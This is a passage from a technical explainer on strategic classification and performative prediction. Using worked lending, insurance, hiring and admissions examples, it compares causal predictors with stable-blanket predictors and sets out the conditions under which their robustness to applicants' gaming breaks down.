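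Góis and colleagues trace how the loss grows when a bank approves only applicants whose predicted chance of repayment reaches some threshold. Applicants who change their features to get approved stop once their prediction equals the threshold. If 40% of them default, these defaults add an average of 0.4 × log₂(10), or 1.3 bits, per applicant who moves to a threshold of 90%, and 2.7 bits at 99%. More applicants reach the threshold this way when proxies are easier to change or budgets for changing them are larger. Under a causal predictor, those who move to a threshold of 90% repay 90% of the time.

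A bounded loss can still be high. Half of applicants in the lending model have family backing, so H(U) is 1 bit and the bound is above 1 bit. A bank that predicted 50% for everyone would have a loss of exactly 1 bit, which is already below the bound. The causal predictor also does better than its bound. Its loss would be 0.97 bits if everyone had a low income and 0.72 bits if everyone had a high one. In the logistic example, the causal predictor's loss rises from 0.84 bits for an applicant at −1 to 1 bit once she reaches the cutoff, entirely because her outcome has become harder to predict.

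Whether a predictor that relies on proxies has unbounded loss also depends on the loss function. No classifier's error rate can exceed 100%, and a bank that kept all its predictions between 5% and 95% would never have a log loss above 4.3 bits on an applicant. The theorem shows that an uncapped predictor that relies on proxies can be confidently wrong about people who game it, but not that they will game it enough to make the causal predictor the better choice.

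Zero transfer error requires a correct list of causes, enough records at every income that applicants might reach, and no arrow in the causal graph between the unrecorded variable and the causal feature. Suppose 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners had family backing. High earners would repay 92% of the time, and the bank would predict 92% for any low earner who raised her income. But raising their incomes would not give low earners family backing, so a representative group of those who did so would repay only 68% of the time, and the causal predictor would have a transfer error too.

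### Performative stability

A bank that retrains its predictor on new applicants may find that each new version changes applicants' behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor performatively stable if it is still optimal on the data its own deployment produces. In terms of their D(θ), a stable θ_S satisfies

θ_S = the θ that minimizes the expected loss of θ on D(θ_S)

The distribution on the right stays fixed while θ varies. A performatively optimal predictor minimizes the expected loss of θ on D(θ), so the minimization accounts for how the data change with the predictor. In the earlier example of unequal gaming, the stable weight was 1/3 and the optimal weight was about 0.29.

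A causal predictor can be stable without retraining. Suppose the distribution of the outcome given its recorded causes stays the same whatever predictor the bank deploys, and the bank has learned that distribution. Its predictor is then optimal on every D(θ), including the one it produces, so refitting on new data returns the same predictor.

The workshop paper *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (Kulynych, 2022) makes this claim in a causal model of how predictions feed back into data. Its two published abstracts differ on the features required. In one, Kulynych concludes that a predictor using only direct causes of the outcome needs no further adaptation. In the other, the predictor might need none if its features form a Markov blanket, a set that makes all other variables uninformative about the outcome.

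A Markov blanket normally includes effects of the outcome, so the second claim can't hold for every kind of strategic response. In the three-variable example, the cause Xc and the effect S form a Markov blanket of Y, yet the bank had to lower its intercept when everyone inflated S by the same amount. The claim for direct causes is safer, provided no hidden common cause links them to the outcome.

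A stable predictor can also be a poor one. In the earlier case, the outcome is good if x + u is at least 0. If 52% of applicants have u = 1, a bank that estimates the chance of repayment from x and approves anyone above 50% will set its cutoff at −1. With a budget of 1, applicants between −2 and −1 move up to the cutoff, and 24% of the bank's decisions are wrong. Retraining on new data will still give the same cutoff, because 52% of the people between −1 and 0 repay. The cutoff of 0 is also stable and has no error, but the bank will never find it by retraining.

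Stability also matters to rejected applicants who receive recourse, which is advice from the lender on what to change. If many people follow the advice, the data shifts and the lender may refit its model, so an applicant who followed it may be refused again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proves that recommended actions may become invalid in this way if they change non-causal variables or are influenced by them.

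The argument for stability also assumes that a prediction affects the outcome only through the features. In many settings people act on the prediction directly, as when a hospital treats patients a model has flagged. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, give an example in which risk rises with a feature X and passes 50% at X = 0.5. Staff treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and treatment removes the risk. In the resulting data, people with X above 0.5 appear safe, so a retrained model flags none of them and they go untreated.

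No predictor is stable in this example, even if X causes the outcome and there is no hidden common cause. If the model predicts a risk above 50%, the person is treated, which makes the prediction too high. If it predicts a risk below 50% for the same person, she goes untreated and her risk is above 50%, so the prediction is too low. Boeken and colleagues instead try to estimate what the risk would be if nobody acted on the model. That generally requires additional data, such as a record of who was treated.

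## Whether the causal parents are the best stable set of features

The stable blanket is also an invariant set, and it may predict better than the causal parents. Kühne and colleagues compare the two in what they call a prediction-intervention game between a decision-maker and agents.

### A game with a list of manipulable features

The decision-maker starts with past data, a causal graph and a list of the features that agents can change. The game has three steps:

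1. The decision-maker commits to a predictor f.
2. Agents see f and replace the equations for any features on the list, choosing whatever replacement serves them best.
3. The decision-maker suffers the expected loss of f on the resulting data. If several replacements serve the agents equally well, the one that is worst for the decision-maker counts.

Agents cannot intervene on the outcome itself. Formally, a single agent chooses equations for the whole population, but Kühne and colleagues show that many individuals, each choosing the best values given what they have observed so far, would have the same average effect.

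The bank does not need to know what each change costs, as it does with Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm. But finding the best predictor for such a game is generally hard, so Kühne and colleagues compare predictors based on different invariant sets.

### Which features belong in the stable blanket

The paper's running example has five features, X1 to X5, and agents can change X1 and X4. The table gives a lending version with the same manipulable features and stable blanket. The outcome Y is the applicant's financial health.

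| Feature | Place in the graph | Can applicants change it? | In the stable blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, income | Cause of Y | Yes | Yes |
| X2, age | Cause of X1, Y and X4 | No | Yes |
| X3, electricity payment record | Effect of Y | No | Yes |
| X4, bank balance on the day of application | Effect of Y and X2 | Yes | No |
| X5, account tier | Effect of X4 | Only through X4 | No |

Income and age belong in the set because they are causal parents.

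The electricity record is an effect of financial health, and it is safe to use because nobody can alter the equation that produces it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Y given income, age and the record is proportional to

P(Y | income, age) × P(record | Y)

Applicants' interventions change neither factor, so a given record means the same after they respond as it did before.

The bank balance fails this test because an applicant can borrow money from a friend for a day, which changes how the balance depends on Y. The account tier also fails, because her current bank bases it on the balance. Kühne and colleagues use the term "forbidden descendants" for the manipulable direct effects of the outcome and everything downstream of them.

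The stable blanket consists of the causal parents, the direct effects of the outcome that are not forbidden, and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, if electric heating made bills larger and late payments more common, the type of heating would belong in the set. It would help the bank judge whether a late payment reflected weak finances or a large bill.

After the bank publishes its rule, applicants may start to base their balance on things that did not affect it before. For example, someone with a poor electricity record might borrow more from her friend. The bank can still use its old graph to find the stable blanket, as long as these new influences include neither the outcome nor any forbidden descendant, and no action depends on its own consequences. Kühne and colleagues consider this realistic when applicants make all their changes before submitting an application.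 It is less realistic when they can change one feature, see what happens and then change another.

### What leaving out a safe effect costs

The earlier numerical example had a cause Xc, an outcome Y = Xc + ε and a manipulable effect S = Y + η. This example adds a second effect, T = Y + ζ, that nobody can manipulate, where ζ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Before anyone responds, the best predictor is the plain average of whichever of Xc, S and T the bank uses. The table shows this predictor's expected squared error when everyone inflates S by the same amount.

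| Features used | No inflation | S inflated by 1 | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xc (causal parent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Xc and T (stable blanket) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Xc, T and S | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using only the cause doubles the error without making the prediction more stable. Using all three features is best when inflation is below about 1.22.

Niklas Pfister and colleagues, who introduced the stable blanket, showed that it is the best invariant set on average. In Lemma 2, Kühne and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in every environment agents can produce, no predictor that avoids the forbidden descendants has a lower expected loss than the one based on the stable blanket. This holds because the other permitted features give no further information about the outcome once the bank knows the features in the blanket, and the average outcome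 given the blanket is the same in every environment. The lemma covers losses for which the average outcome is the single best prediction, such as squared error and log loss.

The improvement over the causal parents depends on correctly identifying which features applicants can manipulate. If applicants found a way to inflate T, the stable-blanket predictor would be as vulnerable as the earlier rule based on Xc and S, and would do worse than the causal predictor once inflation passed 1.41. A bank that is unsure which effects applicants can alter therefore has a reason to prefer the causal parents.

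### When agents respond to the choice of predictor

Lemma 2 compares predictors in a fixed environment, but agents may respond differently to different predictors. Theorem 3 shows that the stable blanket is still at least as good as the parents for two kinds of agent:

- Adversarial agents want to make the decision-maker's loss as large as possible. The stable blanket's loss is no higher in any environment, so its largest loss is no higher either.
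- Self-interested agents get a benefit proportional to the prediction and pay a cost for changing their features. In any given environment, both predictors have the same average, namely the average outcome. Every intervention is therefore worth the same to agents under either predictor, so they choose the same one, and Lemma 2 applies.

For other objectives, the parents can do better. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample that we can read as a case of car insurance. Half of drivers make a claim if they have no safety package, and a third do if they have one. The package includes a sensor that detects exactly which of its users will claim. The sensor reading is always zero for drivers without the package. Having the package is the only causal parent of a claim, and the stable blanket adds the sensor reading, which drivers cannot tamper with. The insurer's loss is the Brier score, the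 expected squared error of a predicted probability.

| | Nobody has the package | Everybody has it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor's prediction | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Causal predictor's Brier score | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| Stable-blanket prediction | 1/2 | 1 for a third of drivers, 0 for the rest |
| Stable-blanket Brier score | 1/4 | 0 |

Suppose drivers want a low average squared prediction, so high predictions hurt them disproportionately. Under the causal predictor, the package lowers this average from 1/4 to 1/9, so they buy it and the insurer's loss is 2/9. Under the stable-blanket predictor, the package would raise the average from 1/4 to 1/3, so they don't buy it and the insurer's loss is 1/4. The stable-blanket predictor is the more accurate one, but it deters drivers from an action that would have made them easier to predict.

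A simple cutoff can have the same effect. Suppose the insurer gives a $100 discount to anyone whose predicted chance of a claim is below 40%, the package costs $80, and drivers care only about money. Under the causal predictor, everyone who buys the package gets the discount and gains $20. Under the stable-blanket predictor, a buyer has only a two-thirds chance of the discount, worth about $67 on average, so nobody buys. The insurer's loss is again 1/4, compared with 2/9 under the causal predictor, and half of drivers make a claim instead of a third. Theorem 3 therefore does not extend to the approve-or-refuse rules common in strategic classification, where the benefit jumps at a cutoff.

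### Preparing for the worst intervention

A bank that does not know what applicants want can choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all the interventions they could make. The bank's loss in the game cannot exceed that risk.

Under Theorem 5, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, including those that use forbidden descendants. The theorem requires that agents can make strong interventions. For every environment, there must be another in which the features in the blanket have the same distribution but the forbidden descendants add no information about the outcome beyond what the permitted features provide.

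The proof follows the shuffling argument for Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem, but replaces the shuffled data with this second environment, where a rival's extra features are useless.

The requirement holds if agents can replace every manipulable direct effect of the outcome with pure noise, and if no other direct effect lies downstream of a manipulable one. Kühne and colleagues suggest a medical case in which the effects of a patient's health are sensor readings and questionnaires, each of which the patient can falsify separately. In the numerical example, the requirement fails if applicants can inflate S by no more than 1. Averaging all three features then gives a worst-case error of 0.44, lower than the stable blanket's 0.50.

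Choosing a predictor by its worst-case error can also be too cautious. Kühne and colleagues describe a game in which one predictor has a worst-case error of 4/3 and the stable-blanket predictor has an error of 1. But agents who want low predictions have no reason to choose the intervention that produces the error of 4/3, and the first predictor's error in the game is 2/3.

### A manipulable feature worth using

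The condition on downstream effects also matters. In another counterexample, the outcome Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a test result X1 depends on both Y and a setting X2. The result always equals Y when X2 is 0, but is wrong with probability p < 1/2 when X2 is 1. Agents can choose X2 based on their own Y.

The setting is a manipulable effect of the outcome Y, and the test result is downstream of the setting, so both are forbidden. Y also has no recorded causes, so the stable blanket is empty. With no features to use, the predictor gives everyone a probability of 1/2 and has a Brier score of 1/4.

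A better predictor trusts the test result completely when the setting is 0. When the setting is 1, it predicts 1 − p after a positive result and p after a negative one. It has no error at the first setting. At the second, its expected squared error is

(1 − p) × p² + p × (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

so its Brier score is at most p(1 − p) whatever agents do. With p = 0.1, that is 0.09, compared with the stable blanket's 0.25.

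The two features are not an invariant set. For example, if only people with Y = 1 chose setting 1, the setting would reveal everyone's outcome. The predictor works because agents can make the test wrong at most 10% of the time. A feature can therefore remain useful even if its exact relation to the outcome changes.

For regression with squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the condition on downstream effects has equations under which another predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. But every graph also has equations under which the stable blanket is optimal, for instance if the causal parents completely determine the outcome. A bank therefore cannot decide from the graph alone whether to use forbidden features, because it also needs to know how strongly agents can affect them.

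### Earlier ways to balance stability and information

The same choice between informative and stable features arises with other kinds of distribution shift. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that does not require knowing the causal graph, the kind of intervention or the variables it affects. The method predicts the outcome in a target environment from measurements of the other variables there. A bank has no such measurements when it first publishes a rule, because applicants have not yet responded to it.

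Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, do assume a known graph and a list of variables whose equations may change arbitrarily. Their ideal predictor still uses these variables, but treats the values of these variables as if set from outside. The values then carry no information about the outcome by themselves, though they can help interpret other features. In the test example, this approach gives the predictor that beats the stable blanket.

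Past data are not always enough to calculate the ideal predictor. The method therefore searches among versions that can be calculated from those data and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out past data. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which this rule selects a predictor with a past error of 0.25 over the stable-blanket predictor, whose past error is 0.67. After agents respond, the selected predictor's error can rise to 0.75, while the stable-blanket predictor's stays at 0.67.

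Both the stable blanket's worst-case guarantee and this method are designed for large interventions. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) contrasts methods for arbitrary shifts with methods for shifts of limited size. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) propose a method for limited shifts in *Anchor regression*. It minimizes the worst-case risk over a particular class of bounded shifts.

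The numerical example shows why a bound on the shifts helps. Suppose applicants can shift S by at most A in either direction. The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error gives S a weight of 1/(3 + 2A²) and splits the rest equally between Xc and T.

| Largest shift, A | Weight on S | Worst-case error | Stable-blanket error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
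| 2 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

For any finite bound, the bank does best by keeping some weight on S. As the bound grows, the weight approaches zero and the predictor approaches the stable-blanket predictor. But the error can be large if the bank underestimates the bound. If it prepared for shifts of at most 1 and applicants shifted S by 3, its error would be 0.72.

### Hidden variables and feedback loops

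The results so far assume that the bank has recorded every relevant variable and that no variable influences itself through others. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) relaxes both assumptions.

When some variables are hidden, the stable blanket may have several candidates. Suppose X1 is an effect of the outcome, agents can shift X2, and a hidden common cause links the noise in X1 to the noise in X2. Either feature may be safe to use without the other, but a predictor that uses both can fail because it uses X2 to estimate the noise in X1, and the right estimate depends on how far agents have shifted X2.

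The bank must therefore drop one of the two, along with everything downstream of it. Xiang calls the most informative remaining set a "stable frontier", and uses the term "stable blanket" only when every choice leads to the same frontier. This happens, for example, if each chain of hidden common causes between a manipulable feature and an effect of the outcome contains only one feature that the bank could drop.

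Kühne and colleagues use this extension to analyse a light-tunnel experiment, and they show that the graph may not determine which frontier is better. They add a feature X3, which equals X2 plus noise that shares a hidden cause with Y. Dropping X2 also removes X3 and leaves X1, whereas dropping X1 leaves X2 and X3. The outcome Y has variance 1, and a is the strength of its effect on X1.

| Features used | Error when a = 2 | Error when a = 1/2 |
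|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| X1 and the difference X3 − X2 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The last predictor beats both frontiers because the difference cancels any shift in X2. So the best stable predictor may depend on a combination of features that we couldn't get by choosing an invariant set.

In the original lending example, applicants can manipulate the shared credit line, which has a hidden common cause with repayment. The bank has to drop it, which leaves only income. Income is the recorded causal parent, so it is also the best stable set. But if a hidden common cause also linked income and repayment, and applicants could change their incomes, the graph would not guarantee that any set of features was invariant, including the causal parents.

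Feedback loops arise when, for example, weak finances lead people to borrow and the interest weakens their finances further. Xiang treats all the variables in a loop as a unit, because even variables far from the outcome in the loop can carry information about it. If there are no hidden variables, a unique smallest set of features is both informative and stable. The result assumes that agents do not intervene on the loop containing the outcome, so it would not apply to a bank whose applicants could respond to its rule by paying down their debts.

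## Conditions under which the robustness fails

A causal predictor is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and lending can violate them in several ways. Some of the resulting errors are as large as those from a gamed proxy. Most of the examples below use one equation, so that we can compare the errors:

Y = X + U

Here Y is a borrower's financial health, X is her income relative to the average, and U is everything else that affects her finances. U has mean 0 and variance 1.

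### A hidden common cause of the feature and the outcome

Suppose U also affects income. For instance, good physical health may help people earn more and spare them medical bills. Let income be X = U + V, where V is independent of U and also has mean 0 and variance 1. Income still causes financial health, because raising X by 1 raises Y by 1.

A bank that regresses Y on X finds a slope of 1.5, since people with higher incomes in its records also tend to have a higher U. Its prediction, 1.5X, misses by (U − V)/2, so the expected squared error is 1/2. Now suppose everyone raises X by b and U stays the same. Financial health rises by b but the prediction rises by 1.5b, and the error becomes

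1/2 + b²/4

The bank's error grows along the same curve as in the earlier proxy example, where everyone inflated a figure in their credit file, even though the bank has used only a true cause of the outcome. If it had predicted X instead, using the structural slope of 1, it would have missed by U whatever b was, and its error would have stayed at 1.

A model can therefore use a causal feature without using its causal effect. The slope of 1.5 measures how much better off high earners are, and the slope of 1 measures how much a raise would help. These two quantities are equal in the graph that Góis and colleagues study, because their unrecorded variable does not influence the causal feature.

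Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, split the error of any predictor into three terms. Write f(X) for the causal function, which is X in this example, and h(X) for the predictor. The expected squared error is

E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + Var(U) + 2E[U(f(X) − h(X))]

For the rule 1.5X, the terms are 0.5, 1 and −1 before anyone responds. The last term is negative because income carries information about U. If a lottery reassigned incomes but kept their variance the same, income would carry no information about U, so the last term would be zero and the error would be 1.5. For the causal function, the first and last terms are always zero.

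The causal function has the lowest worst-case risk whenever at least one of the agents' possible responses makes the features independent of the hidden variables. In the environment produced by that response, every other function has an error of at least Var(U), which is the causal function's error in every environment. Christiansen and colleagues prove the same result for linear predictors when agents can shift the features without limit in every direction.

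If applicants can shift X by at most B in either direction, the bank can do better than the causal function. The slope with the lowest worst-case error is (3 + B²)/(2 + B²), and that error is (1 + B²)/(2 + B²). For B = 1, the slope is 1.33 and the error is 0.67. But the bank can do worse than the causal function if it underestimates B. With a slope of 1.33, it does worse once the shift exceeds 2, and at a shift of 3 its error is 1.56.

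Learning that the slope is 1 is the harder problem. If U and V are normally distributed, the bank's records look exactly as they would if the causal effect were 1.5 and the remaining noise, with variance 1/2, were independent of income. The bank cannot tell which slope is correct by collecting more records of the same kind. It needs some change in income that is unrelated to U, and instrumental-variable methods use such changes.

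### When the people who adapt differ in unrecorded ways

Even if income and U are independent in the old data, they may not stay independent. Suppose income X starts with variance 1 and is independent of U. The regression slope is then 1, the same as the causal effect, and the error is 1. Now suppose that after the bank publishes its rule, each applicant's income changes by exactly U, rising for people in good health and falling for people in poor health.

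The causal predictor still misses by U, and its error is still 1. But the best predictor on the new data has a slope of 1.5 and an error of 1/2, because the new data have the same distribution as the data in the health example above. The causal predictor is as accurate as before but no longer the most accurate. A bank that retrained would adopt the slope of 1.5, and a uniform rise in incomes would then make its predictions less accurate.

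If people with little else to fall back on instead worked hardest to raise their incomes, each income might change by −U. The best slope would then be 0.5, again with an error of 1/2, and a bank using a slope of 1.5 would have an error of 2.5. So the bank would need to know who adapts even to tell whether to raise or lower its slope.

When the outcome is yes-or-no, selective adaptation also makes the causal predictor's predicted probabilities wrong, as in the earlier case where only low earners with family backing raised their incomes.

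Christiansen and colleagues give an example in which past data can help little. Agents set X to some multiple of a hidden variable. The past data show how this variable affects income and the outcome, but not its scale, so we cannot work out how far such agents will move. Even if the causal effect is known, no predictor learned from the past data can be guaranteed to come close to the lowest worst-case risk. The example still gives a reason to keep the causal slope, because its error stays the same while the error of any other slope can be arbitrarily large.

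Generalization becomes possible again if hidden variables influence the new feature values only through the old ones, as when everyone gets the same raise. Christiansen and colleagues call such interventions "confounding-preserving". If the bank also knows the causal function over the range that applicants can reach, it can calculate the new distribution in advance. Real applicants are unlikely to respond so evenly, because how hard it is to earn more surely depends on health, family and many other things that a bank doesn't record.

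### When the recorded value is not the cause

Banks do not observe income itself. They observe a figure on a form or a payslip, and the graph is

recorded income ← income → repayment

The recorded figure is a proxy because it shares a cause with repayment but does not affect it. The standard model of gaming that Podimata sets out allows the misreported feature to be the recorded value of a true cause.

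Suppose true income has variance 1 and is independent of U, and the bank predicts financial health from the recorded figure with a slope of 1. If everyone overstates their income by m, the error is

1 + m²

An inflation of 1 gives an error of 2 here, compared with 0.75 for the earlier rule that averaged a cause and a proxy. A false report causes a larger error when the bank relies on a single feature, because that feature gets all the weight.

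Whether applicants lie depends on what lying costs compared with improving. Suppose a convincing false payslip costs $500 in the opening example, where the cutoff was $30,000 and each extra $1,000 of income cost $300 in effort. An applicant on $28,000, who would have spent $600 on a real raise, now buys the payslip instead. So does the applicant on $25,000, who would otherwise have left his income unchanged. Earning the difference is still cheaper only for people less than about $1,700 below the cutoff.

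The bank can deter forgery by verifying income. If it checks one application in ten against payroll records, and a forger who is caught loses $6,000, a false payslip costs $1,100 on average and nobody buys one. Where checking is impractical, the bank should give recorded income less weight, as it would any other proxy that applicants can manipulate.

Honest mistakes in the income records cause a different problem. If the mistakes have variance 1 and are unrelated to everything else, the regression slope falls from 1 to 0.5 and the mean squared error rises to 1.5. When everyone then actually raises their income by b, the prediction rises by only b/2, and the mean squared error grows to 1.5 + b²/4. A noisy record of a cause can therefore make the bank's predictions less accurate even if no applicant lies. Records can also cover too short a period. For example, Kühne and colleagues mention drivers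 who change how they drive while an insurer monitors them.

### When agents change the outcome or its unrecorded causes

The slope of 1 gives the effect of a raise that leaves U unchanged, but many ways of earning more also change U. Suppose applicants raise their incomes by b by moving to a city where higher rents absorb half the gain. The prediction rises by b but financial health rises by only b/2, so even with the correct causal slope the error is 1 + b²/4. Recording rent as a second causal feature would fix this case, but the bank would have to anticipate the problem.

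Agents can also act on the outcome itself, which the theorems about causal predictors and stable blankets rule out. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies agents who can change their features only by changing their outcomes. Its main example is Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 model of hiring, in which the outcome is whether a worker is skilled and the feature is a test score. Workers cannot fake the test, but they can invest in acquiring the skill.

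An employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff θ. Training raises a worker's chance of being hired by the difference between the pass rates of skilled and unskilled workers. She trains if the wage times this difference is more than her training would cost. The share of skilled workers is therefore

π(θ) = G(w × [P(score > θ | skilled) − P(score > θ | unskilled)])

where w is the wage and G(c) is the share of workers whose training costs at most c.

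For example, let scores x run from 0 to 1, with density 2x for skilled workers and 2(1 − x) for unskilled ones. If training costs are spread evenly between zero and the wage, the formula gives π(θ) = 2θ(1 − θ). Suppose the employer earns $20,000 after wages on a skilled hire and loses $10,000 on an unskilled one.

| Cutoff | Workers who train | Skilled share among those scoring 0.9 | Profit per applicant |
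|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −$10,000 |
| 0.366 | 46% | 89% | $5,900 |
| 0.454 | 50% | 90% | $6,400 |
| 0.900 | 18% | 66% | $600 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | $0 |

If the employer hires everyone or nobody, training brings no reward and nobody trains. Between these extremes, the distribution of skill among people with a given score depends on the hiring cutoff, even though no one has gamed anything.

Predicting from causes of skill, such as schooling, would not protect an employer in this market. If other firms hire by test score, workers train in response to those firms' cutoffs, and the share of skilled workers at each level of schooling changes for every employer. The distribution of scores given skill stays the same. Somerstep and colleagues describe this as a form of subpopulation shift, meaning that only the mix of skilled and unskilled workers changes. An employer can correct its predictions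 by estimating the new share of skilled workers and applying Bayes' rule. The test score is the reliable feature here, although it is an effect of skill, because workers can change it only by changing their skill.

The example also shows that a stable rule may not be optimal. The cutoff of 0.366 is performatively stable because it is the best choice given the 46% of workers who train in response to it. An employer that anticipates the response chooses 0.454, which raises both its profit and the share of skilled workers. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this ordering holds more generally, under assumptions about wages, profits and how well the test separates skilled from unskilled workers.

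Hiring nobody is also stable, because workers who expect to be rejected don't train, and untrained workers aren't worth hiring. An employer could therefore hire from one group of workers and reject another with identical abilities, and each policy would be optimal on the data it produced. When the test separates skilled from unskilled workers almost perfectly, an employer that anticipates responses closes most of this gap, because it profits from having both groups train. However, when Somerstep and colleagues simulated a more elaborate market, anticipating employers discriminated about as much as reactive ones. Workers usually became more skilled under anticipating employers but were worse off overall.

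### When the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those it selects

A bank observes repayment only for the applicants it lends to. This does little harm if approval depends only on recorded features and the bank approves some people at each income, because approved applicants at a given income are then representative of all applicants at that income.

The robustness fails when approval also depends on something unrecorded that affects repayment. In the lending model, low earners repay 60% of the time if they have family backing and 20% if they don't. Suppose loan officers interview low earners and approve only those with backing. The bank's records will show a repayment rate of 60% at low incomes. If the bank then replaces the interviews with a rule based on income, expecting 60%, only 40% of the low earners it approves will repay, because half of them lack backing.

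Selection also undermines attempts to learn causal effects from agents' responses. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, consider a college that predicts applicants' future grades from their high-school grades and SAT scores. Applicants' backgrounds affect both these results and their later grades, so an ordinary regression is biased. An earlier method, by Keegan Harris and colleagues, used the college's own changes to its published rule as an instrument. If the college puts more weight on the SAT, applicants work harder on it for reasons unrelated to their backgrounds.

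That method works if the college sees everyone's later grades. If it sees only the grades of those it admits, changing the admission rule also changes whose grades it sees. Putting more weight on the SAT might bring in more students from advantaged backgrounds, and the college could not tell whether their grades were due to extra study or to background.

Vo and colleagues propose changing the rule so that it alters effort but not selection. The college admits applicants by rank and then, in another round, multiplies all its weights by the same positive number. If all applicants respond with the same effort, everyone's score rises by the same amount and the ranking does not change. The college therefore admits the same mix of students in both rounds, and any difference in their average grades comes from the difference in effort.

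For example, suppose applicants raise each result by as many points as its weight, and college grades depend on high-school grades with a coefficient of 0.5 but do not depend on the SAT.

| Weights on SAT and high-school grades | Extra rise in SAT | Extra rise in high-school grades | Rise in college grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (1, 1) to (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| From (1, 3) to (2, 6) | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

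The college does not know the coefficients, but the two rows give it two equations. Going from the first row to the second adds 2 points to the rise in high-school grades and 1 point to the rise in college grades, so the coefficient on high-school grades must be 0.5. The first row then implies that the coefficient on the SAT is zero.

When colleges compete, applicants respond to the rules of every college they care about, and whether an admitted student enrols depends on which other colleges have admitted her. A college can keep its own ranking fixed and still get a different mix of students because a rival has changed its rule. Vo and colleagues therefore require all the colleges to rescale their weights in the same pair of rounds. In their simulations, two colleges that did so recovered the causal effects, while colleges that rescaled at different times did not. When a third college joined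 two that were already coordinating, the estimates of all three improved.

The repair assumes that all applicants respond alike, which excludes the selective adaptation described earlier, and it requires rivals to synchronize their admission rules, perhaps under a regulator. A college may also gain little from it. A college that wants its own students to have high grades must both pick strong applicants and encourage applicants to study, and the best weights for that purpose generally differ from the causal effects. In a simulation with one college, admitted students had an average grade of 2.53 under the best weights and 2.51 under both the estimated causal effects and an ordinary, biased regression. Vo and colleagues see the causal effects as mainly useful for letting a regulator check that a rule does not discourage applicants from improving or unfairly reduce their chances.

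### When agents move beyond the range of the data

Applicants may also move to incomes for which the bank has no records. Suppose the records stop at X = 2, and Y = X + U fits them perfectly. Beyond that point, financial health may keep rising with income or level off. If it levels off and applicants at 2 raise their incomes to 4, the bank predicts 4 where the average outcome is 2, and its mean squared error is 1 + 2² = 5. Income causes financial health in both cases, and the bank cannot tell from its records which case holds.

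Christiansen and colleagues prove an impossibility result for extrapolation. Suppose the causal function could be any continuous function, and agents can reach a whole region outside the range of the past data. Then for every predictor and every number c, some model fits the past data exactly and makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the lowest achievable worst-case risk by at least c. This holds even if the bank knows the causal function perfectly within the old range. Kühne and colleagues' results on invariant sets do not help, because they do not address extrapolation.

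To generalize, the bank has to restrict the functions it considers possible. It can again generalize exactly if the function's values within the old range determine its values everywhere else, the bank knows the function within that range, and the responses either are confounding-preserving or include one that breaks the link with the hidden variables. Linear functions and polynomials of a fixed degree meet the first condition, as do smooth curves that continue as straight lines beyond the data. NILE, an estimation method from Christiansen and colleagues, assumes a curve of this last kind. It uses an instrument to estimate the curve inside the range and then extends it in a straight line, but the bank cannot check from the old data whether that extension is right.

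A weaker assumption is that the function's slope never exceeds some value K in either direction. Two such functions that agree at the edge of the data can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. If every response makes the features independent of the hidden variables, the bank's worst-case error is then within

4K²δ²

of the lowest achievable. For K = 1, this bound is 0.25 at a distance of 0.25, and it reaches 1, the full variance of U, at a distance of 0.5. Mere smoothness therefore helps only close to the existing data. A cautious bank could keep its prediction flat beyond the edge, which limits the gap between the prediction and the causal function to Kδ and the extra error to K²δ².

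The decision-maker can partly control where agents move. With a single feature and an approve-or-refuse rule, applicants who move stop at the cutoff, so placing the cutoff where the bank has many records keeps them in that range. This is less reliable with several features, because an applicant can reach a combination that nobody had before even if each value is ordinary. Choosing the cutoff this way may also conflict with accuracy, since the strict cutoff that removes all error in Góis and colleagues' model may lie where the bank has few records.

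### Telling the failures apart

Several of these failures look the same in a bank's records. If repayment falls among people with a given recorded income, applicants may be overstating their incomes, people who raised their incomes to that level may differ from those who already earned that much, or earning more may have brought new expenses. Retraining would lower predicted repayment in each case, but payslip checks would address only the first. The bank therefore needs evidence from outside its records to choose a remedy.

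| Condition | What breaks | How one could check |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden common cause links the feature and the outcome | The regression slope differs from the effect of changing the feature | Compare the slope with the effect of a change unrelated to the hidden cause, such as a randomly assigned grant |
| Adaptation depends on unrecorded causes | The outcome given the feature shifts | Compare people who moved to a feature value with people who were already there |
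| The recorded value is not the cause | The prediction rises without the outcome | Audit a random sample against independent records |
| Agents change the outcome or its unrecorded causes | The outcome changes at fixed values of the recorded causes | Follow people whose recorded causes stay the same, and ask those who moved what else changed |
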